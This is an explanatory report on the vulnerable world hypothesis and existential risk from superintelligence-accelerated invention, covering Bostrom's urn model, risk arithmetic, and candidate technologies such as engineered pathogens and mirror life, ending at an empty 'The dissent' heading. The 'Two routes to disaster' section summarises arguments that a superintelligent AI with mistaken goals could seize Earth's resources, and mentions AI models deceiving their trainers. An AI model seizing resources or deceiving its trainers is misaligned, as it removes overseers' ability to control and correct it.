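# Irreversible Risk from Transformative Technologies and the Transition to Superintelligence

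## What does the argument claim?

Irreversible risk from transformative technologies is a topic in philosophy and security studies. It concerns inventions that could kill a large part of humanity or permanently cripple civilisation, and the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring such inventions before people can guard against them.

According to the argument, AI that outperforms human researchers would produce decades' worth of inventions in a few years. Some of the inventions would be weapons or easy to turn into weapons, and a few might be worse than anything in today's arsenals. Laws, treaties, vaccines and shelters would still take roughly as long as they do now. For a while, then, people would have these weapons before they had the means to protect themselves, and the harm done in that time could be permanent.

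The argument claims that continued invention risks reaching a point where devastation becomes extremely likely by default. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who has done most to develop it, says in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that whether this will happen is an open question, and adds only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it won't.

### Four terms

An **existential catastrophe** is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by how many people they reach (one person, a locality, the whole world) and by whether the victims can recover. He reserved the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted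 a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction must be premature to count as an existential catastrophe.

**Civilisational devastation** is a lower threshold, which Bostrom set in 2019. It covers any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He chose a lower threshold because he wanted to know what could justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance or much stronger world governance, and a disaster need not kill everyone to justify them. He reasons that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept a good deal more of it if nothing else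 could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

**Superintelligence** here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) also requires the AI to be capable of revolutionary technological and economic advances on timescales much shorter than those of today's civilisation. This report leaves out that requirement because it assumes something the argument has to establish, that very clever machines would speed up invention in the physical world.

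**The transition** is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence, and society changes with it. In Bostrom and colleagues' picture, cheap machines take over almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions help build better ones, and the gains spread to medicine, energy, transport and the rest of technology. They assume this picture and do not try to prove it.

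### The premises

Five premises carry the argument.

1. Attainable technologies could devastate civilisation.
2. Superintelligence would bring those technologies within reach in years.
3. Someone would use them, through malice, incentive or error.
4. Defences and institutions would not be ready.
5. Some of the losses would be permanent.

The conclusion is that the transition to superintelligence carries a risk of irrecoverable loss by default, meaning if the world makes no unusual effort to prevent it.

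Premise 1 is about what is physically possible. It can be true of a weapon that nobody has thought of yet, so it is hard to refute or support. Premise 2 makes the worry a near-term one.

The three motives in premise 3 call for different remedies. A lone killer acts from malice. Incentives can push ordinary governments towards the same result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a nuclear-armed state that expects its rival to acquire an effective missile defence, and so is under pressure to strike before its own weapons become useless. As an example of error, Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and instead produced a modified mousepox that killed every infected animal. It also killed half of the vaccinated mice, which is a small piece of evidence for premise 4.

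Premise 4 depends on invention speeding up while human thought, negotiation and learning do not. If every process in history ran ten times faster, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for a speed-up of invention without a matching speed-up of human decisions, institutions or physical defences. They compare it to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. A critic who denies premise 4 must therefore argue either that invention will not accelerate that much or that AI will speed up the defenders too.

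Premise 5 is easy to overlook because the first four already describe something terrible, but those four do not add up to an existential catastrophe. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. Someone could accept that superintelligence will lead to weapons that kill a billion people and still think the survivors would rebuild. For that person, the argument gives enough reason for alarm about civilisational devastation but does not support claims about the whole human future.

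How worrying the conclusion is depends on how likely each premise is, given the ones before it. If each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. These figures are only illustrative, and the calculation somewhat understates the risk because there are several candidate technologies and many possible users, and one bad combination would be enough.

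None of this tells anyone what to do. Advice to hurry, to wait or to build controls first needs a further premise:

6. The alternative that the adviser recommends carries less risk than the default.

This premise often goes unstated. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that very fast progress would pose distinctive problems, but they say explicitly that they are not arguing it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. A century of slow invention also has dangers, and people would live with them for longer.

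Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains arguments that use the same danger to support opposite policies. Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructed the book's reasoning as a map of arguments. One argument on the map supports slowing down. It relies on the principle of differential technological development, which favours holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Another supports an early start. Its premises are that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and that an effort that starts early takes longer to succeed because its tools are more primitive. An early start would therefore leave more years for preparation. Both arguments start from the belief that superintelligence is very dangerous, but they differ on what would happen under each policy, and that disagreement belongs under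 premise 6.

### Two routes to disaster

Superintelligence could cause a catastrophe directly, or it could invent means that people then use against one another.

In Betz's reconstruction of the 2014 book, the case for the destroyer route rests on three claims about the machine. A superintelligent system could take control of the Earth's resources. Its intelligence would not determine its final goals, so it could be brilliant and still pursue something worthless to humans. And almost any final goal would give it a reason to acquire resources as a means. Together, these claims suggest a system that takes over and leaves no room for human civilisation. A mistake in the system's goals would be enough to cause this, even if nobody intended it.

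The inventor route does not depend on any of those claims. The AI may do exactly what its users ask, and the danger comes from what some of them ask for. Bostrom and colleagues list the two as separate policy problems. Their AI risk category covers control of the system's own behaviour, while their category for failures of global coordination includes the possibility that superintelligence leads to a biological or nanotechnological "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once invented. They write that stopping such a device could require extreme and novel forms of agreement, surveillance and restraint among states.

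The six premises above describe the inventor route. Distinguishing it from the destroyer route matters most when choosing remedies. Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, are trying to close off the destroyer route. Even if they succeeded completely, the inventor route would remain open, because a perfectly obedient system would help a murderer unless its makers had also trained it to refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper largely to oppose the view that alignment decides everything, with humanity either losing control of AI or using it to solve all its remaining problems. They argue that some dangers would arrive before an aligned superintelligence could help.

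In practice the routes can combine. A hostile AI might design a pathogen as its weapon, and rivals racing to build superintelligence might neglect both kinds of danger. But evidence about one route often isn't relevant to the other. For example, an experiment that finds AI models deceive their trainers is relevant to the destroyer route but has little to do with how easily a small group could make a plague.

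### Where the argument came from

The worry began with the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it, but nobody could keep the discovery back. Bostrom uses the episode to show that a scientist who hides the reason for silence will persuade few people, while one who explains it spreads the dangerous knowledge. Szilard then joined Albert Einstein in a letter of warning to President Roosevelt. They meant the letter as protection, but it helped set off the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. In his July 1945 petition to President Truman, Szilard described the first bombs as only a beginning, with "almost no limit to the destructive power" that later work would bring.

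By the 1980s, scientists thought a nuclear war might kill everyone, rather than several hundred million people at most, as they had earlier estimated. Some argued that this was only about ten times worse. The astronomer Carl Sagan changed how people counted the loss by objecting, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), that this comparison leaves out everyone who would have lived later. If the population stays level, people live about a hundred years, and humanity survives for ten million years, a typical span for a successful species, then some 500 trillion people are still to come. Extinction would therefore be about a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions. This conclusion depends on counting the absence of future people as a loss, which some philosophers deny. Sagan also held that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims,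 and this requirement applies to his successors' predictions too.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that the danger was shifting from states to individuals. The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials, protected information or large-scale programmes. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might require only knowledge, and their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off once. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that companies were developing these technologies for profit, which makes them harder to confine than a government weapons programme. He proposed relinquishment, meaning giving up the most dangerous lines of research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were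 inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Their disagreement was about what was later written down as premise 6.

The astronomer Martin Rees popularised the argument in *Our Final Century* (2003), where he gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100.

Bostrom began turning the worry into a field of study with a 2002 paper that defined existential risk and listed scenarios. He ranked them roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, so his argument covered both superintelligence and other technologies from the start. He also argued that ordinary caution fails because people learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents through repeated experience, and nobody can learn from an extinction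 that way. In a 2013 paper he argued that even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. His 2014 book concentrated on superintelligence as the cause of destruction. In a 2019 paper he returned to technology in general. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asked whether the urn contains a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

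Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) shifted the emphasis from death to lost potential. The book defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that covers permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse added a claim about pace. They think it more likely than not that AI would drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, if the world keeps scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down. If the history of nuclear weapons were replayed at ten times the speed, the Manhattan Project would start in October 1926 and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. They expect similarly rapid progress to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly and keep it raised for many years.

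## Could an invention destroy the civilisation that makes it?

In Bostrom's urn, the white balls are beneficial inventions, and the grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. People have drawn many of both and have gained enormously overall. Inventions have helped to destroy other people's civilisations, as European ships and weapons did in the Americas, but apart from a few disputed local cases such as Easter Island, no society seems to have been destroyed by its own invention. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, so if the urn holds a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

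### Easy nukes

Bostrom shows what a black ball would be like by imagining that physics made nuclear weapons easy to build. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. In his example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, and Szilard realises this in 1933.

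Secrecy would fail first, because of the same problem the real Szilard faced. With Einstein's help, the hypothetical Szilard might persuade the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. The government would then have to close university departments without saying why, and some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason. One might tell a colleague to impress him, another might publish on principle, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently.

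The government could try to remove the materials instead. Metal is too common for that. Police could confiscate glass and batteries, but broken glass would remain for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and curious people would be blowing up cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live with constant police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and the explosions stop only when nobody is left who can build a bomb. The survivors would remember how the bombs were made, so the danger would return as soon as they relearned how to make glass and generators.

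The story shows how little anyone could do if such a technology turned up, though it is not evidence that one exists, since its physics is false. It also shows how little people knew beforehand. In 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading authority on the nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", and nobody yet knew whether a bomb would be hard or easy to build.

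### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Put loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

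1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a serious crime, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states think their vital security is at stake.
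3. **Diverse motivations.** The world contains a large number of actors with the usual human range of motives. Many of them pursue money, power or comfort. A few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The word "semi-anarchic" covers disorder at two levels. Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom adds that even well-run states do not fully control their own citizens, which is why murders happen in all of them. A society can survive a few murders, but it might not if each murderer could kill a million people.

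Even if the hypothesis is true, which Bostrom leaves as an open question, the world may escape devastation. A vulnerability begins when people discover the dangerous capability and ends if they develop an affordable protection. They could also leave the default condition in time, through much stronger policing or world governance.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by who would do the damage and why.

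| Type | Example | Who acts | Why they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | A few individuals or small groups, out of many who could | Hatred, extortion, delusion, curiosity |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states | Fear or gain makes the destructive act attractive |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | A very large number of ordinary people and firms | Each gains something and does only slight harm |
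| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets | Responsible people using a new technology | They believe it is safe, and they are wrong |

A Type-1 technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom doubts that a bulky bomb of a few kilotons would qualify if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one, because most cities would probably escape. But if the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Easy nukes qualify because hundreds of people acting independently might each destroy a city, even though no single bomber could devastate civilisation.

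In a Type-2a case, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, particularly missiles on submarines, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion could wreck other warheads over a much wider area. The side that struck first might then have survived almost unharmed while the other was wiped out, so two governments that wanted peace could each have felt compelled to attack. The real situation may not have been far from this. Bostrom cites a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for a period the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number.

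In a Type-2b case, nobody can cause devastation alone. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the planet was heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. He admits that complex life might never have evolved on such a planet, and offers a less remote variant in which industry had depended heavily on chlorofluorocarbons, which trap a great deal of heat and which governments phased out to save the ozone layer. To show how weak the incentive could be, he imagines an act that saves each person some fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he suspects that less than 1% of income would tempt half the world. He concedes that the figure could be higher, because people may be more reluctant to cause harm than to fail to do good.

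A Type-0 catastrophe can happen without ill will or bad incentives. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the Trinity test of 1945 confirmed this. Before the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The yield was 15 megatons, because they had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, and both did. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the earlier calculation had been the mistaken one and the atmosphere could have ignited.

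Even that example is not a pure Type-0 case. If the Los Alamos scientists had put the chance of ignition at 1%, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would, which would make it a case of bad incentives (Type-2a). Bostrom therefore reserves Type-0 for disasters that would happen even if everyone involved were well coordinated, because they had honestly misjudged the danger.

His cleaner example is a particle accelerator that produces a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that converts whatever it touches into more of itself. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) puts the yearly risk of such disasters below one in a trillion, assuming that cosmic rays would trigger them at least a thousand times more often than accelerators would. But competent people miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Bostrom thinks a hidden flaw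 in the analysis is far more likely than a one-in-a-trillion accident, so the published bound probably understates the risk.

Experts disagree about whether technology could cause vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey of 20 experts, in which 11 gave a 0% chance that even arbitrarily advanced technology could cause it and five gave 90% or more. The five reasoned that a sufficiently motivated civilisation could eventually do anything physics allows. Their answers have little bearing on the coming century, since the machines they had in mind included accelerators with the radius of the Sun.

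### The Type-1 arithmetic

The Type-1 danger depends largely on how many people are able to destroy civilisation. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that N people have this ability and that each uses it with probability p in any year, independently of the others. The mean wait for the first disaster is then 1/(Np) years. If p is one in a million, the mean wait is one year for a million people and a hundred years for ten thousand. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − p)^(Ny), so the median wait is about 0.7/(Np) years, or eight months in the first case and 70 years in the second.

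Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, published a model of this form. To gauge N for biotechnology, he searched the medical database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.5 million authors, of whom roughly 180,000 had written five or more papers. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same equation with 180,000 people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying civilisation, and gets a median survival time of 3.8 years. If an attacker would also need a lot of money and staff, so that only 2,755 people or organisations qualified, the median becomes 251 years.

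So the result depends heavily on who counts as capable, which nobody knows for a technique that doesn't exist yet. Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms than write papers about genetics.

The other number, p, is even harder to estimate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. As evidence, he cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. But p has to be the chance that a person both tries and succeeds. If only one attempt in a thousand works, the mean wait for a success among the million people in the first example is a thousand years instead of one.

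The model also assumes that both numbers stay constant, which is unlikely over long periods. Sotos calculates that a median of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of capable people grows by 1% a year. Better defences would lengthen the median by reducing the number of people who could carry out a successful attack.

A more basic assumption is that the first attack ends everything. In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. That implies around a thousand releases in the first year, yet humans last 8,000 years on average before they die out. This is probably because each plague also kills potential attackers, so attacks become rare once few people are left. If the figures were right, plagues would devastate civilisation almost at once, but humanity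 would die out only much later.

Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the overall Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, although the formula suggests it would double the wait. His estimate is low because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Devastating civilisation might take one willing person or ten thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual would prevent the devastation only if the number of people required lies between the new size and the old one, and a factor of two covers a small part of that range.

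Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that policy can affect who joins the residual. He suspects that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create many of its members. His main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. The suggestion is reasonable, but a novel is weak evidence for it. And if one person is enough to destroy a civilisation, reducing the number of such people will not help much unless none remain.

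### What past survival proves

Humanity's long survival is good evidence that it is safe from natural dangers, but not that it is safe from its own inventions. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower than one in 14,000, and probably lower than one in 87,000. They also say that no such guarantee applies to dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological war.

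The same method provides very little reassurance about nuclear weapons. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, but even if the chance of nuclear war had been almost 3% a year, there would have been a one-in-ten chance of getting through those 81 years without one. The record therefore cannot rule out such a rate, and at that rate the world would be unlikely to get through another century without a nuclear war. Historians can learn more from the crises themselves, but they disagree about how great the danger was. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, and notes that the prominent security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low.

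Counting inventions instead of years doesn't help much either. Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, argue that if the urn does hold a black ball, someone needs to quantify the catastrophic risk from human ingenuity. One difficulty is that a long harmless record may be weak evidence about an equally long future. Suppose that before the first draw every possible share of black balls, from none to all, seemed equally likely. After n harmless draws, the chance that the next n are harmless too is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely more than a half whether n is a hundred or a hundred million. This starting assumption is gloomy, because it treats an urn full of black balls as no less likely than one with hardly any, and a more hopeful assumption would give a more hopeful answer. Still, a good record is most informative about a future much shorter than the past, and if AI speeds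 up invention, the second n draws will take far less time than the first.

Survivors are also a biased sample. Nobody survives to record the destruction of their own planet, so every observer finds that their planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that the Earth's age alone cannot rule out cosmic disasters that sterilise a typical region every 10,000 years. They therefore use the date the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had reached them. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they infer, with 99.9% confidence, that sterilising disasters strike no more than about once per billion years. They note that this limit does not in general cover disasters that depend on human technology.

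*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies the same worry to the fossil record and calls the resulting error "anthropic overconfidence". Other writers use the term "anthropic shadow". For example, if a catastrophe strikes 50 of a hundred planets, and observers later appear on only five of those 50 but on all of the others, then 55 planets have observers. Only five of the 55, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past, so observers would judge it rare even though it struck half of all planets.

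How much this bias matters for human history depends on how observers arise. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of that process. If extinction usually came within a thousand years, the few lineages that produced scientists would mostly have done so unusually fast, and their scientists would look back on a short past. Humanity's 200,000-year record is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. In the simplest model, the bias changes the bounds on that rate by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if observers need a long and nearly fixed time to develop, close to the whole 200,000 years, which the researchers consider implausible because biology and culture involve so much chance.

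The bias also shrinks when a disaster leaves witnesses. An event that just reached Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation would leave 85% of the world's people alive to know about it. The absence of any such event since 1945 is therefore real but limited evidence.

Humanity is a single survivor, so other civilisations would make a better sample, but astronomers have found none. Sotos suggests that biotechnology may have destroyed them. In his model, if a million people in a civilisation each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying it, only one civilisation in 10<sup>24</sup> would still be communicating after 56,000 years. But the absence of other civilisations is just as easy to explain if intelligent life hardly ever arises, so it is weak evidence that inventions destroy civilisations.

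### Is invention really a draw from an urn?

Ćirković thinks Bostrom relies far too much on the metaphor of inventors drawing balls blindly from an urn, and adds that luck is notoriously hard to prove. In his view, technologies form a tree in which each grows out of others that people already understand, so researchers could map the tree, identify the technologies Bostrom calls "black balls" in advance and avoid them. He compares a layman, who sees thousands of mysterious parts in a broken car, with a mechanic, who knows roughly what each group of parts does.

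Bostrom accepts much of this. He says the original urn cannot account for differential technological development, because nobody can hold back dangerous inventions if every ball's colour is a surprise. He therefore gives the balls textures that hint at their colour. He ties some together with strings, so that drawing one drags out others, and makes the urn long and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of people grabbing for money, fame and citations.

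These changes help the critics in one respect, because clues make it possible to avoid some black balls. But having a crowd draw the balls makes things worse, because its members choose what is profitable, and one person who ignores a warning can undo everyone else's restraint. Clues can mislead too, as Rutherford's did. The apocalyptic residual could also use a good map of the tree to find dangerous technologies. Bostrom mentions this danger briefly when he says that risk assessment can spread harmful information, and it is a serious difficulty for Ćirković's proposal.

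*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an invention's danger depends on what has already been invented. Easily made nuclear weapons would be much less dangerous in a world that already had explosion-proof buildings, and an engineered plague would be less dangerous if cheap vaccines came first. The essay assumes that every dangerous invention has at least one antidote, and that a technologically mature civilisation would be safe. Under those assumptions, only the order of inventions matters, and developing several at once improves the odds that a danger and its antidote arrive together.

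The point about order is correct, and Bostrom's account of vulnerabilities that open and close already allows for it. The assumption that every danger has an antidote is much more doubtful. Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear explosions, and that destruction could keep its advantage even at the highest level of technology. The essay supports the assumption with an estimate that harmless inventions outnumber black balls by at least 500 million to one. But having many harmless inventions does not guarantee that one of them would stop a particular weapon, or be in use in time.

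### Can anyone prove the hypothesis wrong?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also points out that statistics cannot settle the matter until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn. The phrase "at some point" in the hypothesis sets no deadline, so a thousand safe years would not refute it. Even an unlimited run of safe years would be compatible with it if the world built much stronger policing and governance in the meantime.

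The hypothesis is also easier to satisfy because it has no deadline. If every invention had a one-in-a-million chance of being a black ball, the chance of at least one black ball in a million inventions would be about 63%, and it would approach certainty as inventions continued. This supports Bostrom's modest claim that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. It gives much less support for worrying about the next few decades, because a black ball ten thousand years away would also make the hypothesis true.

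Claims about particular technologies are different, because people can check them. Teller feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which would have made it a black ball, and physicists tested this first with calculations and then by detonating a bomb in the desert. Physicists also know why nobody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. For any real candidate, researchers can ask what materials and skills it would take, how many people have them, how many people it would kill and whether a defence could be ready in time.

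## Which technologies could do it, and can they be defended against?

This literature repeatedly discusses six technologies. They differ in how much harm they could do, who could obtain them, what would stop them and how much invention they still require.

| Technology | Credible harm | What limits access now | Main defences | How speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hundreds of millions of deaths in a large war | Scarce materials, state-sized programmes | Deterrence, arms control | They exist |
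| Engineered pathogens | Anything from a local outbreak to a pandemic worse than any natural one | Laboratory skill, equipment | Early detection, masks, clean air, vaccines | Dangerous germs exist, the worst imagined ones don't |
| Mirror life | Possibly much of the living world | Nobody can make it | Very little after a release | Probably a decade or more away |
| Drone swarms | Deaths in proportion to the number built | Factories, range, control | Barriers, interception | Small drones exist, vast armies of them don't |
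| Atomically precise manufacturing | Unknown, and it could supply other weapons | Nobody can do it in general form | Unknown | Very |
| Cyberattack on vital systems | Long failures of power, water or banking | Skill, access to the systems | Repairs, backups, manual control | Attacks exist, a civilisation-wide one doesn't |

Much of the table follows from Joy's point about weapons that copy themselves. Killing a billion people with bombs or drones would take an enormous number of them, but a small group could start a plague with very little material.

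### Nuclear weapons and drones

States already hold enough nuclear weapons to devastate civilisation. Whether a full-scale war could kill everyone depends largely on nuclear winter, the cold and crop failure that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight around the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full exchange with today's arsenals, a more optimistic view than Sagan's in the 1980s. They worry more about future arsenals. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, and a vastly larger economy could afford far more warheads. But governments may choose not to build them. The world is much richer now than in the mid-1980s, yet it has about 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000.

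Small groups find nuclear weapons hard to obtain because the materials are scarce and states guard them. Better advice from an AI model would not make the weapons much easier to obtain, but a cheap new way of producing the materials would. Physical protection against a nuclear attack is poor, and missile defence can tempt a state to strike first.

Drones are easier to build. Engineers can already make agile winged drones the size of a bumblebee, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for each person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. Their figure for the volume of each drone is wrong by a factor of two, but with the right figure, 8.2 billion drones would still fill almost exactly one hangar.

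Storing the drones would be easier than building or using them. Each one would have to reach its victim on a tiny battery, recognise a person and get past walls and windows. Building billions of them would take a large industry, so the likely owner is a state or a very big company, unless automated factories become common. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. That is a serious problem for armies and for anyone a government wants to kill, but it is far from enough to show that a swarm could devastate the whole world.

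### Engineered pathogens

Most writers regard an engineered pathogen as the most pressing candidate. In theory, someone could combine fast spread, long dormancy, resistance to treatment and very high lethality, which rarely occur together in natural diseases. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single release could kill most people on Earth without large preparations such as stockpiles of protective suits. Nobody has made such a pathogen, and nobody knows how far one organism can combine those properties. A pandemic can kill tens of millions without that combination, as the natural influenza of 1918 did.

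The main obstacle to making a biological weapon is practical skill. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Governments have overcome this obstacle, and both the Soviet Union and apartheid South Africa ran secret biological weapons programmes. But governments, unlike death cults, have a reason not to release a contagious germ, because it would spread to their own people.

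The best defences would work even against germs that nobody has seen before. For many airborne diseases, these include masks, protective suits and far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. Monitoring for new pathogens would give people more time to use them. All of these exist in some form, but very few buildings have the lamps, and stockpiles of good masks are far too small to supply everyone.

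Governments also try to prevent the most dangerous research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. The policy governs only federal funding, and according to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. It also exempts purely computational design unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, although the rules apply once someone proposes to make the result in a laboratory. An interagency group is to monitor AI's role in such work.

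### Mirror life, a danger recognised in advance

Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism would reverse the handedness of all these molecules. Evolution could never produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to flip every kind of molecule at once, so one could come only from a laboratory.

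In 2019 the U.S. National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Five years later, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, recommending that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had held mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most had at first been sceptical of the danger.

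Their reasoning starts with the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the fragments. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria get through the skin, gut and lungs all the time, and a healthy body clears them. If the body could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They would not need to be adapted to humans, or to any other species, to do this.

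Outdoors, viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies, and keep infecting people, animals and crops from soil and water. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, though they do not predict this outcome.

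They are also pessimistic about defence. A laboratory could make its mirror bacteria dependent on a substance that doesn't occur in nature, but evolution or human error might undo this safeguard, and another scientist could deliberately remove it without much difficulty. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean, so the bacteria would keep spreading and evolving there. Unlike an ordinary pandemic, which eventually runs out of people to infect, this one might have no natural end.

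#### The dissent

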